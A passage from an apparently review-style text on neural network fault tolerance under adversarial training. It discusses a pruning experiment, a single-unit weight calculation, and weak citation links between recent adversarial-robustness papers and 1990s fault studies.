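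Wu and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest loss of all the methods they compared. But it did not give the highest accuracy on attacked test images, because the network had not yet learned the training images well enough.

### Why adversarial training might weaken a network

Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes away from the training examples, and that faults then push it back. This explanation seems incomplete, because a boundary farther from the examples should be able to move more before the network misclassifies ordinary images. There must be some further reason why the same faults move it so much more than in a network trained without adversarial examples.

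Lack of spare capacity is another possibility. Wu and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran showing that a network needs more capacity to be robust, which might leave less to absorb faults. But Dangarikar and Merkel's own pruning experiment counts against this. They removed the smallest weights from adversarially trained networks, retrained them and then deleted 40% of the remaining weights:

| Weights pruned beforehand | Accuracy after losing 40% of the rest | Standard deviation |
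|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 31 points |
| 20% | 81% | 14 points |
| 40% | 94% | 1 point |
| 60% | 89% | 7 points |
| 80% | 72% | 17 points |

The pruned networks did no worse on average than the full one, and the moderately pruned ones may have done better. They should have done worse if spare capacity were the problem. The result fits Segee and Carter's finding that unused weights do not serve as backups, although retraining after pruning may also have helped.

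A calculation for a single unit suggests a third explanation. Suppose the unit must output 1 from two signals, 1 and 0.9. If an attacker can change each signal by up to a fixed amount, the largest possible change in the output is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is smallest with a weight of 1 on the stronger signal and 0 on the other. For random noise, the sum of the squared weights matters instead, and the best weights are about 0.55 and 0.50. If the first weight is lost, the unit built to resist the attacker outputs 0, while the unit built to resist noise outputs about 0.45.

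Relying on a few strong signals can therefore protect a network better against worst-case input changes, while using all of them makes it more tolerant of faults. If this also happens in deep networks, it would explain the trade-off and why adding a separate penalty for weight sensitivity works. None of these experiments tested this, but one could check whether adversarial training makes a few weights in each unit larger relative to the rest.

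### Two literatures with few links

The newer researchers' reference lists suggest that most of them did not build on the older fault studies, even though the mathematics overlaps heavily. None of the 59 works that Wu and colleagues cite is a fault study from before 2000. The oldest reference in Weng and colleagues' paper is from 2011. They describe their paper as "the first step to study the sensitivity of neural networks to weight perturbations", but Stevenson, Winter and Widrow had studied the same subject thirty years earlier.

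Tsai and colleagues cite Widrow and Lehr's 1990 review only in passing. They present their work as the first on simultaneous adversarial changes to inputs and weights. That may be true, but Piché had already analyzed random errors in both by 1992.

The researchers' methods also suggest that they were unaware of the older work, though missing citations do not prove it. Wu, Weng, Stutz and their colleagues all started from techniques for adversarial inputs and applied them to weights. Researchers who began with hardware faults cite more of the history. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss fault studies from the 1990s alongside adversarial examples, and Dangarikar and Merkel use Segee and Carter's 1991 paper on pruning.

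Stutz and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Neti and colleagues and a 1994 paper by Chiu, Mehrotra and others, but set both apart as studies of structural changes such as removed units. They omit Murray and Edwards's training with weight noise and Clay and Sequin's limit on each unit's contribution, which are the older work closest to their own.
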